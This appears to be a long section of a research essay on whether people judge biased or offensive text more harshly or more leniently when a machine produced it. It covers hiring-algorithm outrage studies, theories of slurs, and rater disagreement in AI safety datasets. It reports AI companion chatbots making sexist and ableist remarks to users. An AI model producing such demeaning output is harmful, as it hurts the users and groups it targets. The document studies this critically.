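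This is still a guess, and it rests partly on small studies that found no differences, which are weak evidence. An experiment could test it by showing participants the same demeaning sentence, attributed to a person, a chatty assistant or a bare text tool. Some participants would rate the sentence when the speaker itself asked them to, and others would rate it on a form unconnected to the speaker. Heyselaar needed 132 people in two groups to rule out a medium-sized effect. This design has six groups, so at the same group size it would need about 400 people, and several times as many if the effects are as small as the replications suggest.

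## The view that people excuse machines for bias

Suppose a cleaner signs up with an agency that ranks its applicants, and people from her part of the country keep ending up at the bottom. She loses the same work whether a manager or a computer program does the ranking. If it's a manager, most people who hear about it will ask why, and will soon suspect that the manager dislikes people from there. With a program, there is nobody obvious to suspect, so people may assume that something went wrong with the data and be annoyed much as they would be by a wrong gas bill.

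Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) named this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. They argue that outrage at discrimination depends on seeing a prejudiced motive, and that people see less of one in an algorithm because they don't think it has much of a mind. They expected motive to matter especially in hiring, where an employer can have many respectable reasons for preferring one candidate to another, so observers usually have to guess the real one.

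It was also reasonable to predict that people would be angrier at a biased algorithm than at a biased recruiter. An algorithm can turn away thousands of people while a recruiter can turn away hundreds, which should matter if people judge by the number of victims. People also tend to condemn unusual wrongs more than familiar ones.

If people are less outraged by bias when it comes from a machine (the "outrage deficit"), the public may undercount bias most where it affects the most people. Each applicant sees only one score, so someone has to compare many scores to find the bias, and anger is one reason people do that. A company that replaced a prejudiced manager with an equally biased model would get fewer complaints, even though it treated applicants no better.

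### Eight studies of biased hiring

The studies draw on a real case. Amazon developed a program to screen job applications, but it marked down applicants whose CVs contained phrases like "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

In the first study, 240 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that receives many applications from women and hires almost none of them. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of selection, where each application gets between one and five stars. Some participants read that a human-resources specialist awarded the stars, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 did. In both versions, the screener systematically gave women lower ratings than men.

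On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 72 and the algorithm's at 54. They also rated the algorithm as more objective (51 against 25), which fits the *machine heuristic*, the mental shortcut that a machine is objective, systematic and accurate. Participants then rated their agreement that the screener discriminated against women, treated people differently according to their gender, and treated men and women differently. All three statements were true in both versions of the story, yet agreement averaged 89 for the specialist and 80 for the algorithm. This difference is smaller than the other two but more important for counting failures.

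People can reasonably feel less anger at a program than at a sexist person, but that doesn't seem to make the program's ratings any less unequal. This gap is the best evidence in the eight studies that people undercount the bias itself, rather than just reacting to it more calmly. However, some readers may have thought that "discriminated" implies a motive, so the part of the gap that reflects factual judgments could be smaller than nine points.

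The second study asked 770 people how far they agreed that they were angry, outraged and disgusted at the screener's actions. Average outrage was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.42), so people were less outraged by the algorithm but far from indifferent.

Bigman and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference a third factor could account for. Participants rated the algorithm 15.3 points less prejudiced than the specialist. For a given kind of screener, each extra point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 of a point more outrage. Multiplying the two gives the gap in outrage that perceived prejudice would produce:

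$$15.3 \times 0.85 \approx 13.0$$

The actual gap was 12.3, so perceived prejudice could account for all of it. It could still account for most of the gap after the researchers allowed for whether people thought the discrimination was intentional. But the calculation can't show whether the perceived prejudice came before the anger. People may call the screener sexist because they are already angry.

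The researchers repeated the comparison with other groups, and with discrimination by race and age:

| Participants | Kind of discrimination | Outrage deficit (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 770 Americans | Gender | 0.42 |
| 122 people | Race | 0.80 |
| 241 people | Age | 0.34 |
| 241 people | Gender | 0.46 |
| 1,503 people, roughly representative of the UK | Gender | 0.26 |
| 240 people | Race | 0.39 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Gender | 0.34 |
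| 783 Americans and Canadians, in four groups | Gender | 0.28 |

Weighted by sample size, these results average about 0.35. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the human version would be more outraged than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 60% of the time. The smallest sample produced the largest effect and the largest sample the smallest, so the true effect is probably closer to the lower figures. In two of the studies, the researchers recruited more participants after the first batch showed no significant difference in outrage, which makes a false positive more likely. But they publicly registered the extra recruitment in advance, the results held up after a statistical correction, and all eight comparisons showed a difference in the same direction. The evidence for the outrage deficit is much stronger than the evidence for politeness to computers.

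The Norwegian participants worked for five companies that supply technology to banks and financial firms. They imagined that either a Mr. Davie or a program called COMPNET had controlled the hiring of engineers at their own company and had penalised any CV containing the word "women's". On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 6.60 for Mr. Davie and 6.16 for COMPNET. The gap was widest among people who said they knew a lot about AI and absent among those who said they knew little, so ignorance about algorithms doesn't seem to cause the weaker outrage at the program. Perhaps people who understand the technology are more certain that it has no ill will toward women. The pattern needs to be replicated, because participants rated their own knowledge and this was the only one of the eight studies that the researchers did not register in advance.

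The same workers also rated how worried they would be and whether the company should apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women. Their answers did not differ significantly between Mr. Davie and COMPNET. With 155 people, a modest difference could have gone undetected, but people can be less outraged by a biased program and still want the bias fixed just as much.

### Does the missing motive explain it?

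To test whether perceived prejudice causes outrage, Bigman and colleagues first varied what participants read about the people who had built the algorithm. Some read that it came from a company with a reputation for hostility to women, where 95 per cent of the programmers were men and men earned more. Others read that it came from a company founded and run by women, which employed and paid both sexes equally.

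Outrage at the algorithm averaged 5.83 out of 7 when its programmers seemed sexist and 4.96 when they seemed egalitarian. With sexist programmers, the algorithm therefore drew almost as much outrage as the human recruiter, who scored 5.85. People seem able to find a motive behind a program's behaviour if they know something damning about its makers. However, the researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist company and let that affect their answers about everything connected with it.

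Their next experiment avoided this problem by never mentioning the programmers. All 737 participants in the analysis read about SigmaEvalu8, which was described to some as a mathematical tool like a supercomputer and to others as "just like a human being", with its own tastes and opinions. The humanlike description raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage averaged 52 in both groups. In this experiment each additional point of perceived prejudice was associated with 0.68 of a point more outrage, so outrage should have risen by about 9 points.

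Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike description makes the algorithm look more prejudiced but also makes people readier to trust and forgive it, and that these two effects cancel out. Other research does find that people trust humanlike machines more. But the result is also what one would expect if perceived prejudice were partly an effect of outrage and not its cause. So of the two attempts to change outrage by changing the apparent motive, one failed, and the one that worked has another possible explanation.

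Chinese research gives the motive account more support. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination*, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) ran six experiments on discrimination by gender, education, ethnicity and age, measuring participants' desire to punish rather than their outrage. In the first experiment, participants wanted to punish a human only slightly more than an algorithm (5.29 against 4.97), and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the second (5.11 against 4.60, *d* = 0.38), and could be explained by participants' belief that algorithms have less free will than people.

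Xu and colleagues then varied free will directly. Participants' wish to punish averaged 3.94 for an algorithm without free will, 4.56 for an algorithm with it, and 4.98 for a human. In the last experiment, they varied how humanlike the algorithm was. The averages were 4.43 for the plain algorithm, 4.97 for the humanlike one and 5.52 for the human, so humanlike features removed about half of the leniency. In the fifth experiment, people who tend to see human traits in things showed no significant leniency towards algorithms, while people who don't were clearly more lenient towards them.

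These results conflict with those of Bigman and colleagues, where the score stayed at 52. The wish to punish may depend more on seeing an agent who could have acted otherwise, while people may be angry at a discriminatory act without seeing one. The Chinese groups were also small, at about 70 people each. Chatbots usually have a name and a conversational manner, so the disagreement affects how we expect people to judge them. The Chinese results suggest that people would excuse a chatbot less readily than a scoring program, though still more than a person. The American results suggest that the chatbot's humanlike manner would make no difference to their outrage.

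A later replication found a larger deficit. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, adapted the materials of Bigman's team for 176 Chinese participants. In one story a technology firm's screener throws out experienced applicants who didn't attend prestigious universities, in another a company lays off mostly people over 35, and in the third an advertising company promotes almost no women. The researchers combined judgments, emotions and willingness to act into one seven-point score for moral response:

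| Kind of discrimination | By a human | By an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 5.05 | 4.14 |
| Age | 5.30 | 4.39 |
| Gender | 5.28 | 4.49 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to two capacities that people think AI lacks: agency, the ability to reason and form intentions, and experience, the ability to feel. They argue that something that can't understand pain seems an incomplete wrongdoer. The idea is plausible, but it's difficult to tell which capacity matters, because participants' ratings of the two correlated at 0.83. People who rated a decision-maker high on one tended to rate it high on the other.

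### Excusing the program but not the company

A company can't benefit from the outrage deficit if people move their anger from the program to the company. Bigman and colleagues tested this by measuring outrage at AeonTech twice, first when participants learned how it screened applicants and again when they learned about the discrimination. Participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start. Outrage at AeonTech averaged 24 when an algorithm did the screening and 11 when a specialist did. After news of the discrimination, these averages rose to 65 and 60. The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but AeonTech still faced at least as much outrage when it used a biased algorithm as when it employed a biased specialist.

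Another of the eight studies found that using an algorithm slightly benefited the company. Participants compared two firms, one with an algorithm and one with a specialist. When the screening disadvantaged women, negative judgments averaged 54 for the firm with the algorithm and 60 for the firm with the specialist. When it favoured women, participants gave the firm with the algorithm less credit, at 42 against 51. This is some support for the motive account, because people who think a program has no intentions should give less credit for good results as well as less blame for bad ones.

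In the last study, 225 men answered questions about a lawsuit in which rejected women accused the company of intentional discrimination. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 out of 100 when a specialist had done the screening and 49 when an algorithm had. But the researchers had told participants that such a case requires discriminatory intent, and the questions were about intent. A participant who saw no intent in an algorithm would have given a lower answer just by applying the rule correctly.

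*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of leniency towards organisations. In this preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, participants held public bodies no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. They assigned more responsibility to a body that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had got it from outside. The result may not apply to software companies, since people may expect more of a government office, and holding a body responsible is not the same as being outraged at it. Still, it suggests that people can excuse an algorithm without excusing the organisation that uses it.

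People may be especially unlikely to excuse an organisation when they can see that it chose a biased algorithm. *Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to companies that chose an accurate but gender-biased algorithm with reactions to companies that chose a fairer but less accurate one. The choice affected how much observers condemned or admired the company, which in turn affected whether they would speak badly or well of it. Whatever observers think about the minds of algorithms, they can object to a manager's decision to knowingly accept worse chances for women in exchange for accuracy.

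### Intentions and outcomes

Discrimination is only one of the harms a machine can cause, and people aren't lenient about all of them. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, 2021) reports dozens of experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Each participant saw either a human or a machine version of events such as an excavator accidentally digging up a grave or a tsunami alert failing to warn a coastal town.

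In cases of unfairness, such as biased hiring or university admissions, people judged humans slightly more harshly than machines. Hidalgo said in City Journal's *Man Judging Machine* that people judge biased humans and machines "quite similarly" for the most part. In accidents, especially those that caused physical injury, people judged machines more harshly. Hu and colleagues cite an exception to the pattern for accidents, an experiment in which a robot pharmacist's prescription errors caused less dissatisfaction than a human pharmacist's.

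Hidalgo's summary is that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". It comes from a statistical model that predicts how wrong an act seems from how harmful and how intentional it seems. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo explains that for machines, perceived wrongness rises almost entirely with harm. For humans it rises with harm multiplied by intention. Leaving out constants, the pattern is roughly:

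$$\text{wrongness}_{\text{machine}} \approx a \times \text{harm}$$

$$\text{wrongness}_{\text{human}} \approx b \times \text{harm} \times \text{intention}$$

An invented example shows how this produces both patterns. Let harm run from 0 to 10 and intention from 0 to 1, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1. A failed tsunami warning has a harm of 9. If a tired official forgot to send it, intention might be 0.1, so the official's failure scores 0.9, while the same failure by a machine scores 5.4. A recruiter who deliberately rejects women might cause a harm of 5 with an intention of 0.9. The recruiter then scores 4.5, while an algorithm with the same results scores 3. With these values, people judge the machine more harshly than the human when the human's intention is below 0.6, and less harshly when it is above.

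Hidalgo also found that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human act, but see a narrower range of intention in what machines do. This makes large differences between humans and machines more likely in both directions.

The model predicts that people will judge a chatbot less harshly than a person for the same deliberate insult (deflation), but more harshly for the same clumsy one (inflation). Suppose a dinner guest warns his host that people from the cleaner's region steal. He presumably means it, so people should judge him more harshly than a chatbot that gives the same warning. But suppose the guest instead uses an outdated word for people from that region, and is mortified when somebody corrects him. His friends will probably soon forget it. A chatbot that used the word would get no credit for meaning well, and people would judge it by whatever harm they thought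 the word did.

That could distort comparisons between chatbots and people, but it might help a company decide which of its chatbot's outputs to fix first. If people judge machines by outcomes, their ratings should rank the most harmful outputs highest, regardless of how spiteful they sound.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this prediction. First, the experiment with sexist programmers suggests that intention does affect judgments of machines, at least when people can trace it to somebody. Second, perceived harm depends partly on who acted. World Economic Forum (2021) describes a scenario from this research in which either a person or a robot writes song lyrics for a record label and plagiarises lesser-known artists. People judged the human's action both less moral and more harmful, though the artists lost the same work. Much of the harm of an insult may come from feeling despised.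 If people think a chatbot can't despise anyone, they may see less harm in its remark as well as less malice.

### From a hiring decision to a remark

Nearly all of this research concerns decisions, except for the lyrics scenario, which involves words but where the wrong is theft. In the hiring stories, readers see a pattern of low ratings and have to work out whether prejudice explains it. In the tip about the silver, the contempt is explicit, so the machine's lack of a motive may do less to soften readers' reactions.

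In the closest test of this view, an AI system gives an openly sexist reason for its decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, told 209 Americans about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system rejects. The system gives no reason, cites a lack of experience, or states that it rejected her because she is a woman. Which of these participants read accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in their blame for the system's developer and 8 per cent for the company using it. For the AI system itself, the figure was about 1 per cent and not statistically significant.

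In a second experiment, 406 people judged a case in which a hospital's AI system decided that a woman with heart attack symptoms could wait. A sexist explanation again raised blame mainly for the developer and had only a small effect on blame for the system. Across their research, Lima and colleagues found that blame for the AI depended mostly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

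These experiments had no version with a human recruiter or doctor, so they can't measure an outrage deficit. But they suggest how people could excuse a chatbot and still report it. The man who received the tip might think it silly to blame software, and so write a furious letter to the company instead. The company would then record a failure, and the count would be no lower than if he had blamed the chatbot.

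Participants in these studies also read about other people's misfortunes, usually in a paragraph or two. Someone who has just lost a job may care much less about the inner life of whatever rejected them. There is a hint of this in the British sample, where men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. Among women the difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant. Bigman and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, the people most inclined to excuse a biased machine are those it doesn't disadvantage, and a company whose raters mostly come from other groups would underestimate the outrage.

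The evidence is mixed on whether people are less willing to act against discrimination by an AI. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were less willing to sign a petition against a discriminatory system when the system was an AI. In *Yapay Zekâ Ayrımcılık Yaptığında*, a master's thesis on reactions to gender discrimination by AI and by humans, Akay (2025) found that people saw the AI as less threatening, but that reading about discrimination by either one didn't significantly change their intentions to take collective action. If human discrimination doesn't move people to act either, an outrage deficit can't reduce action by much.

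The main American experiments and the six Chinese ones were published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most people thought of an algorithm as something that sorted CVs or set insurance prices. The replication by Hu and colleagues shows that the deficit has persisted since then, but its stories still concern software that hires, fires and promotes. People have more reason to suspect that a system has a mind, and so perhaps a motive, when it jokes, apologises and explains itself.

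Finally, less outrage may be the right reaction. Bigman and colleagues explicitly decline to call the deficit irrational or a bias. If a hiring algorithm dislikes nobody, people who are less angry with it than with a person have understood it correctly. Part of the deficit may even come from people being too suspicious of the human. In the AeonTech story, the only evidence of the specialist's motives is the low ratings, which might come from habit or a badly designed scoring guide, yet participants put the specialist's prejudice at 72 out of 100.

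This defence works for anger and blame, because they depend on what the wrongdoer meant and an algorithm has no motive. It works less well for the nine-point gap in judgments of whether the screener had treated men and women differently, because the story had already said that women at AeonTech got fewer stars than men.

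## The view that offence is evidence of harm, whoever or whatever spoke

On the first two views, machines distort people's judgment, making them too hard on a chatbot because it seems like a person or too easy on a program because it doesn't. On the third view, an offended person may simply be right. Suppose the chatbot had used a slur for people from the cleaner's region. The man wouldn't need a theory about the minds of language models to see that the reply was demeaning, just as he could object to the same word on a wall without knowing who had painted it.

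The argument has three steps:

1. A slur demeans a group through its public meaning and the history of its use.
2. That meaning doesn't depend on the mind of whoever, or whatever, produces the word.
3. So someone who reads a slur in a chatbot's reply can correctly judge it demeaning without believing anything false about the chatbot.

If this view is sound, the man's reaction is not a distortion. A researcher who adjusted his rating because the words came from a chatbot might make it less accurate.

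Much of the support for the second step comes from what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* calls derogatory autonomy, the idea that a slur derogates whatever the attitudes of the person using it. Someone who uses a slur for Italians while declaring a love of them has still said something offensive. Speakers also can't make a slur harmless by announcing that they mean nothing bad by it. *Pejorative Language* distinguishes slurring from causing offence, since a slur for Black people used at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates them even if nobody there minds.

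In all these examples, however, the speaker has a mind. They show that a slur can cause harm without a hateful speaker, but not that it can do so without any speaker at all.

### Is it the meaning that hurts?

Stojnić and Lepore (2025) reject the first step in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*. They argue that slurs have no special pejorative meaning, whereas most philosophers who write about slurs assume that they offend because of what they mean. To avoid printing real slurs, they use "mudblood", the Harry Potter insult for wizards whose parents are not wizards.

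Dictionaries and most theories define all the slurs for a group in much the same way, yet some are far more offensive than others. A speaker can also deny any contempt without self-contradiction. "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" makes sense, whereas "John has stopped smoking but never smoked" does not. The slur still offends despite the denial. It offends even in the remark that "mudblood" has eight letters, although quotation marks normally set aside a word's meaning.

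The sting can also spread to harmless words. An instructor teaching a class about filler words said aloud a common Mandarin example, the word for "that", which sounds like an English racial slur. This caused outrage, although according to Stojnić and Lepore nobody was confused about which word it was. In Australia, Krispy Kreme apologised for an advertisement in which doughnuts replaced a letter in "congratulations", making part of the word look like a slur. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the sting attaches to a sound or spelling, not to a meaning or even a particular word.

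Antony (2025) replies in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* that a sound or spelling offends because people recognise it as a particular word. The Mandarin case is difficult to explain on this account, though a sound might bring a word forcibly to mind even when listeners know that nobody has said it.

If Stojnić and Lepore are right, a chatbot's lack of a mind matters even less, because a sound has the same associations whatever produces it. But their view also makes offence weaker evidence of harm. A student who asks a chatbot for Mandarin filler words could be sincerely hurt by a correct answer that demeans nobody, because one of the words sounds like an English slur, even if the student has no false beliefs about the chatbot. Stojnić and Lepore decline to judge whether offence in such cases is warranted. Beaver and Stanley hold that merely mentioning a slur can hurt a listener and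 help to keep a group marginalised. If so, a chatbot that quotes a slur to condemn it may still do some harm.

The tip about the silver is an easier case because it contains no slur. It demeans people through what it says about them, so the first step holds for it whichever theory of slurs is correct.

Reclaimed slurs are a problem for the phrase "whoever or whatever spoke". *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (Popa-Wyatt, 2020) lists two properties of slurs that are in tension. Slurs offend regardless of the speaker's intentions, but the groups they target can reclaim them to express solidarity and pride. The same word can therefore be friendly from a member of the group and demeaning from an outsider. A chatbot belongs to no such group, so a reader might reasonably object to its use of a word they would welcome from a member, and this source effect would not be an error.

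### Words with nobody behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) dispute the second step in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a literal meaning, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind. In one example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. Her intention determines what "bat" means, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the sports equipment, and without any intention nothing would determine which meaning the word had.

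Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to language as a whole. Any set of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker's intentions have to determine which conventions apply, for example, whether "boot" means footwear or part of a car.

Their opponents hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that "Paris" refers to Paris because of the history of the name's use, whatever the speaker believes about the city. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) gives the example of Luke, who has heard only one sentence about the mathematician Peano but can already use the name to talk about him. If one sentence is enough for Luke, a model trained on a vast amount of a community's writing might also be able to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that borrowing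 a word from others doesn't remove the need for intentions. When Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind was meant, the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported.

The argument about offence can work without settling this dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a model's outputs seem meaningful, and that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from them. People can presumably get false beliefs from them too, such as that the cleaner will steal. The argument's second step therefore needs only the weaker claim that competent readers will understand the words in much the same way, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's mind. This claim is plausible for the tip and most slurs.

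A more familiar reply is that intent changes what kind of act an utterance is, just as a shove is an assault but a stumble that leaves the same bruise is not. Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, agrees that language models can't insult anyone, because an insult requires intention, understanding and consciousness. But Aytekin thinks offence at their slurs is still warranted, because the words hurt regardless of intent, they reflect prejudice in the training data and the institutions behind the model, and people can use models to abuse others.

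The last of these reasons concerns insults that people send by machine, so it doesn't apply to a remark that no user wanted. The first shows that the pain is real, but not that the judgment behind it is correct. Counting the pain as both the harm and the evidence for it would be circular. The point about prejudice in the data is stronger, although one bad reply can't establish bias.

Aytekin concludes that people should be offended by what the output represents, not by the AI. On that account, the man may be right that the tip demeans people from the region, but wrong if he feels that the chatbot despises them. As with the biased hiring program, the judgment of what happened is separate from the anger at who did it, but a form with a single box marked "harmful" records both as the same thing.

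### Users who know it is a machine

Some people object to a machine's remarks even though they know it is a machine. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied users of AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend, a lover or a fictional character. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms about companions' discriminatory statements, then interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and tried to correct their companions. In one complaint, a companion told a woman that it didn't have to listen to her because she was "just a woman". In another, a companion threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window during a role-played argument. One interviewee courted a companion who rejected them for being poor, then declared her love as soon as they typed that years had passed and they now had a billion-dollar fortune.

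Seventeen of the 20 described the AI companion as a machine. They generally blamed its discriminatory remarks on the training data, the design or the developers' prejudices rather than on any intent of the companion, but they still objected to the remarks. Nine gave bad replies low ratings or clicked "dislike", partly hoping to improve the system for others. Eleven reasoned with the companion about why discrimination is wrong. Seven told it how angry they were, and one of them argued with it for an hour.

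Participants also considered the role the companion was playing. One found some prejudice fitting for a "playboy" character and usually didn't mind it. Another wasn't sure whether to teach gender equality to a companion playing a man from ancient China. They seem to have judged remarks in context, much as readers of a novel do, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words.

This is good evidence against the idea that only people confused about machines take offence at them, but much weaker evidence that social responses played no part. All 20 participants also described their companions as "babies" who needed careful teaching, and 11 described them as "cosplayers" performing a role. One woman had held a virtual wedding with her companion. She knew that an algorithm drove its behaviour, but its remarks hurt her deeply, and she even suspected that somebody was secretly controlling it. Another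 participant compared the experience to betrayal by a friend. Evidently, a person can judge the words correctly and respond socially to the speaker at the same time.

The interviews can't show how common such reactions are, because Fan and colleagues chose people who had complained, had tried to correct the AI, and had used companions for at least five hours a week for over six months. This excluded anyone who had closed the app without complaining. Even if the researchers had chosen the 20 at random, 17 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. Misogyny appeared in 48 of the complaints and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30, but the researchers had used both as search terms, so the totals are also weak evidence of what companions get wrong most often.

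### Whose offence?

People disagree about what is offensive, which matters if offence is evidence of harm. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless remarks in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone, as in a complaint about mosquito bites. The raters then answered questions about their beliefs.

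For the prejudiced posts, the best predictor of racism ratings was a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Its correlation with the ratings was −0.57, so it accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. People who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.53), while conservatives (−0.44) and strong believers in free speech (−0.47) gave lower ones. The raters' race mattered much less. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59, and their ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

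The correlation with racist beliefs is less surprising because the belief scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion. For example, one of the posts asked why there was no white history month, and someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to see much wrong with that question.

People who scored high on racist beliefs rated the harmless posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Traditionalists found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), though it demeaned nobody. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts that could also contain swearing or slurs, and conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

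Some raters are lenient about prejudice but strict about dialect or swearing, so replacing one group of raters with another could change how the posts rank as well as their average score.

These choices can carry over into automatic systems. Sap and colleagues compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used program that scores comments for toxicity. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference was just short of statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot.

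### Disagreement as information

The usual way to deal with such differences is to ask three to five people and take the average or the majority. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, instead took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and had 123 Americans judge the chatbot's last reply in every one. The raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from four ethnic groups and three generations. A larger set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States.

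Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call the differences between raters diversity and not bias. They argue that people's backgrounds give them different experiences, and that a model has to work for all of them. An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose 100 people, 20 of them from the cleaner's region, judge two replies:

| | Raters from the region who say "unsafe" | Other raters who say "unsafe" | Total |
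|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20 of 100 |
| Reply B | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

The totals are identical, but reply B probably contains something that people from the region recognise and others miss. A panel of five random raters deciding by majority vote would pass either reply about 94 times in 100, and about a third of such panels would include nobody from the region. A company that keeps only the panel's verdict can't later tell how the two replies differed.

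Language models can't reliably fill the gap either. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to follow instructions made them better at predicting human answers where people agree but worse where people disagree.

Researchers can treat disagreement as information and still give some answers less weight than others. Aroyo and colleagues themselves removed 19 of the 123 raters, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from people who would answer differently on another day. And when raters judge whether a post demeans Black people, a low rating from someone who denies that racial inequality exists may be better evidence about the rater than about the post.

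Ethnic group is also only a rough proxy for experience, as the small racial differences in the ratings that Sap and colleagues collected suggest. Even how much a group's members agree depends on the measure. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with each other most by one measure, and white raters did by two others.

### When a 3 isn't a 3

Raters may also agree about which replies are bad but use the scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, looked at this in ratings of AI-generated images, which people from different groups had scored from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Experts with detailed guidelines had separately labelled each image safe or unsafe. For each score *s*, the researchers calculated how often the experts had called images with that score unsafe:

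$$\text{Precision}(s) = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If a group's scores reflect fine distinctions, this figure should rise with each score. For example, it might be 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent for scores from 0 to 4. If another group's figures were 10, 50, 50, 50 and 90 per cent, that group could tell the worst images from the harmless ones, but its scores of 1, 2 and 3 would all mean the same thing.

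When the experts' labels were the standard, groups of Latino and East Asian raters came closest to the second pattern. They separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, but their higher scores were the least reliable sign of greater severity. When Mishra and colleagues instead used the other ordinary raters' judgments as the standard, groups of Black raters did worst, both at making fine distinctions in severity and at telling safe images from unsafe ones. Which groups seem insensitive to severity therefore depends on whose judgments they are compared with. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the ordinary raters as a whole tended to miss.

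Mishra and colleagues also found differences in a collection of 107,620 online comments. Raters aged 18 to 24 followed the crowd's sense of severity most closely, perhaps because the comments came from websites popular with their age group, and they knew the slang. Raters who considered religion important followed it less closely. The method can't explain why groups differ, and the researchers warn against using it to exclude anyone. But these differences mean an average score can rank two outputs in the wrong order even if every rater is sincere and attentive.

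### Differences between raters are not source effects

None of these rating studies shows whether people react differently to a machine than to a person. Every item in DICES is a conversation with a chatbot, and Sap and colleagues never presented a post as a machine's work. Studies of differences between raters keep the source the same, so they can't detect a source effect, which requires changing the source while keeping the raters comparable.

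In another invented example, a company asks two groups to rate the chatbot's tip, and gets the averages in the first column of numbers. The other columns show what the same groups might have said if they had believed that a person wrote it:

| Raters | From the chatbot | From a person, if the chatbot's rating is inflated | From a person, if the chatbot's rating is deflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the cleaner's region | 8 | 7 | 9 |
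| From elsewhere | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the groups is 3 points in every column. It would be the same whether people were too hard on the chatbot, too easy on it or indifferent to the source, so adding more raters from either group would not show which was true. An experiment that compared the chatbot with a person but reported only the average for all raters would show the source effect but not the 3-point gap.

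Bigman and colleagues found tentative evidence in their British sample that the outrage deficit is larger among men than among women. If so, the gap between men's and women's ratings depends on the stated source, and only a study that varies both the raters and the source can measure that dependence.

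## Whether the same words seem more biased or offensive from a machine

Researchers can measure a source effect by showing everyone the same text and varying only what they say about its author. The first two views predict different results. CASA, taken literally, predicts that the tip about the silver offends people just as much when it comes from a chatbot as when it comes from a dinner guest, while the outrage deficit suggests that it offends them less when it comes from the chatbot.

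Few researchers have tested this with insults, but many have with news. Newspapers were using software to write up sports results and share prices before most people had talked to a chatbot, and communication researchers wanted to know how readers would respond to these articles. Some of their experiments tested whether readers found an article biased.

### Balanced news that looks slanted

*Hostile media perception* is the tendency of people with strong views on an issue, whichever side they take, to see balanced coverage of it as slanted against them. Vallone and colleagues described it in 1985, after partisans saw bias in reports that other people found neutral. Later experiments have repeated the finding with many topics, and the effect is usually small to moderate.

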